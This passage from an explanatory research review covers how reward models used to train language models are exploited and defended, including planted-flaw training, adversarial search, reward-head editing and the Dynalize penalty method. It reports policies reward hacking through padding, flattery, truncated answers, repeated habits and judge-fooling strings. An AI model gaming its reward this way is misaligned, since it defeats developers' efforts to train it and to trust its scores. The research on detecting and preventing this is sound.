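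One possible explanation is that checking a multiplication is about as hard as doing it, so Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles, where checking a move is much easier than finding one. The gap was even wider, with the Qwen model recognising 94% of the planted errors and only 8% of the natural ones. However, the researchers measured the match between planted and natural errors only for multiplication, so a poorer match may explain part of the gap in sudoku.

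Models sometimes noticed a mistake but failed to fix it. In multiplication, the Qwen model corrected 99% of planted errors but only 40% of natural ones, and in a quarter of the failures it repeated the same mistake. Training on planted errors raised final accuracy by less than five percentage points on multiplication. On sudoku, it raised accuracy by about ten points for two models and not at all for the third.

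Wu and colleagues also tried prompting language models to make more realistic errors. The models often wrote that they were making a mistake, or made an implausible one. Most planted flaws for reward models come from similar prompts, so they may match natural errors less closely than the flaws in this experiment did.

These models were solving problems, whereas a reward model reads a finished answer and doesn't have to continue it, so it might be less likely to accept an earlier mistake. Because of this difference, the experiment can't show that planted errors fail to train reward models, only that a close match in the errors themselves is not enough.

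### Guessing the flaws or searching for them

A developer can search for answers that a particular reward model overrates instead of guessing. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects a policy. Their method, Adv-RM, adds about 1,000 such answers to ordinary preference data as rejected answers. They compared policies trained with the resulting reward model, an ordinary one, ensembles of reward models, and RRM, which adds answers borrowed from other prompts. Two language models and a larger reward model judged the policies on 128 new prompts.

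With Adv-RM, the policy kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with the ordinary reward model. RRM also performed well, but training with it was less stable. In a simulated version of the experiment, where a large reward model stood in for human preferences, Adv-RM only slightly raised the policy's peak quality and mainly helped quality hold up for longer.

The RewardBench score rose only from 83.3 to 84.0, so a test on held-out pairs would have shown almost none of this gain. Two rounds of Adv-RM took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Using many more than 1,000 of the answers made the policy worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety among them.

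Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, found a smaller benefit. Their method, REFORM, also uses the reward model to find answers that it misjudges, and adds them to the training data. They compared it with an ordinary reward model by best-of-16 selection, reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation. A separate model rated the answers produced with REFORM as no more harmful than those produced with the ordinary reward model, and in some cases slightly less harmful. But they used early stopping in reinforcement learning, which may have ended the runs before reward hacking could appear.

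REFORM also slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary pairs, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each test had 512 pairs, so the drops amount to about three and nine pairs. Pathmanathan and Huang also compared REFORM with RRM, but only on altered answers, such as ones with misspellings or repetition, not on the policies each method produced.

The comparison of Adv-RM with RRM is thus the best available evidence on whether searching for flaws works better than guessing them, and it favours searching. The comparison is not quite fair, because RRM's borrowed answers are usually off topic and much cruder than carefully planted errors. None of these studies compares searching with using a list like the one in OffsetBias.

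Searching doesn't find everything either. In AdvJudge-Zero, fine-tuning a judge on strings that had fooled similar models prevented every collapse. But Gupta and Joshi point out that a new search found strings that the fine-tuned judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

Some high-scoring answers don't resemble any flaw a developer would think to plant. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that top-ranked reward models can score meaningless text above good reference answers, even though they give random text low scores.

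### Editing the reward model instead of retraining it

Developers can also use planted flaws to locate a bias inside a reward model and remove it directly. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) did this with RewardHackBench, the test on which RewardExplainer's reward models improved. The test has 1,203 matched pairs covering 13 patterns of reward hacking, such as false authority, missing steps in an argument, excessive agreement and removed caveats.

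For 784 of the pairs, lawyers drafted or revised the questions and good answers, and GPT-5-mini planted one flaw in each answer while keeping its length and structure. Law students then reviewed the pairs. The other 419 come from LLMBar.

The method relies on the way a reward model computes its score, which is

r = w · h,

where h is the internal representation of the prompt and answer, and w is the final scoring layer, or reward head. For each of the three or four patterns that a reward model handled worst, the researchers took the pairs it misjudged and averaged the change in h from the good answer to the flawed one. This gave one direction per pattern. If P is the projection onto the space that these directions span, the edited reward head is

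w_new = w − αPw.

With α = 1, moving along any of these directions no longer changes the score.

The table gives average accuracy over eight reward models, calculated from the paper's results. The pairs used for the edit and the fine-tuning contained no examples of the last two patterns.

| Patterns tested | Original | Fine-tuned on flawed pairs | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted by the edit | 62.3% | 69.6% | 86.2% |
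| Off-topic answers | 66.8% | – | 72.5% |
| Style over substance | 79.8% | 81.0% | 78.7% |

The edit clearly beat fine-tuning on the targeted patterns, by 13.7 points according to the paper's text or 16.6 based on its table. But fine-tuning used only about 157 flawed pairs, compared with more than 8,000 in OffsetBias. Results were mixed on patterns absent from training, with a moderate gain on off-topic answers and a slight loss on style.

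Liu and colleagues chose α separately for each reward model, and all eight values were above 1, where the edit reverses the bias instead of removing it. If a change along one of the directions added 1 point before the edit, it subtracts 0.25 points at α = 1.25 and 1.5 points at α = 2.5, the value for RM-Mistral. Reversing the bias raises accuracy in a test where the flawed answer is always the wrong choice, but it is the same overcorrection that tie pairs are meant to prevent.

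The researchers didn't train a policy with any of the edited models. A similar edit in BiasReducer reduced padding and flattery in a trained policy, so the idea is promising, but BiasReducer used a different method to find its directions.

### Naming exploits as they appear

Baldo and colleagues leave the reward model alone and correct its score during training. In their method, Dynalize, a large language model reads a sample of the policy's answers every five steps and looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage. It can add one habit at a time to a list of penalties. A smaller model then checks every answer against the list, and the policy's reward becomes

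reward = r − 0.5 × (number of penalties that apply),

where r is the reward model's score. A habit leaves the list when it no longer appears in any of the answers sampled at a step.

Over 200 steps of training for clinical counselling, this produced a list of 20 habits. One was asking the patient several questions at once, which is harmless now and then but not in every reply. More than 90% of replies from a policy trained without penalties showed at least one of the listed habits, with an average of over four per reply. With Dynalize, the average was under two.

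The policy's final score on the external benchmark was 3.80 with penalties and 3.37 without. The same language model proposed the penalties and judged the benchmark, which could have favoured Dynalize, but with a different judge the difference was larger, 4.06 against 3.54. For short stories, the benchmark score was 60.5 with penalties and 54.8 without.

Dynalize's penalties don't depend on predicting what the policy will do, but they always come after a habit has started to spread. Replies beginning with "Okay" spread just as they had without Dynalize until it penalized them. Checking every answer also adds to the cost of training.

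Planted answers cannot directly correct some of the habits a policy develops. In the story-writing run without penalties, the share of reasoning traces that named the Reddit forum behind the prompts rose from 1% to 59%. The reward model never scored the reasoning, so no preference pair could have corrected this directly.

### How many exploits did planted flaws resemble?

Studies have found that policies trained against imperfect reward models exploit them in several ways, some of which clearly match the flaws that developers plant.

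| What a policy learned to do | Closest planted flaw |
|---|---|
| Write only "Thought Process:" or nothing at all | Truncated answer |
| Make its answers longer and wordier | Padding |
| Flatter the user more | Flattery |
| Begin most replies with "Okay" | None |
| End replies with a question that offers two options | None |
| Use the word "galactic" in nearly every story | None |

Researchers already knew about the exploits that matched planted flaws. They had seen padding and flattery in many models' answers before planting them, and Zhao and colleagues made their truncated answers after a policy had collapsed.

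The exploits that match no planted flaw are also harmless in a single answer, such as beginning a reply with "Okay" or setting a story in space. The fault is repeating the same choice whatever the prompt, which a preference pair can't show because it contains only one prompt and two answers. A developer could make tie pairs that differ only in the word "Okay", but would first have to learn that the word matters.

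Still, a reward model can be useful despite some errors. A policy is most likely to find exploits that it already writes often, and many of these are easy to foresee. In the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, rare and harmful triggers tended to disappear without correction. Protection can also extend somewhat beyond the planted examples, as it did in AdvJudge-Zero and *Prover-Verifier Games*.

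Even a temporary effect has value, because developers choose when to stop training. If 1,000 flawed answers let a policy improve for twice as long, as in Adv-RM, they are useful even if the policy eventually hacks the reward model. This is a good argument for planting flaws, but most of the evidence for it comes from flaws that researchers found by search.

The best evidence against relying on planted flaws comes from Baldo and colleagues, who retrained their reward model on a policy's own exploits. They added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000. In each new pair, the rejected answer showed at least one of the 20 habits and the preferred answer showed none. These flaws matched what a policy had exploited better than any developer's guess could. Yet the next policy's benchmark score rose and then fell as before, and most of its exploits were new. Accuracy on held-out pairs was 78.5%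 before retraining and 78.6% after, so it did not reveal the problem.

The choice of preferred answers may also have contributed. The researchers used only answers that scored in the top quarter under the original reward model, so the new pairs could have reinforced errors that the list of habits didn't cover. The task probably matters too. A judge that compares an answer with a reference has relatively few ways to go wrong, and removing the common ones may be enough to prevent a collapse. A reward model for counselling has to weigh tone, tact and clinical judgement in every reply, so there are many more errors for a policy to exploit.
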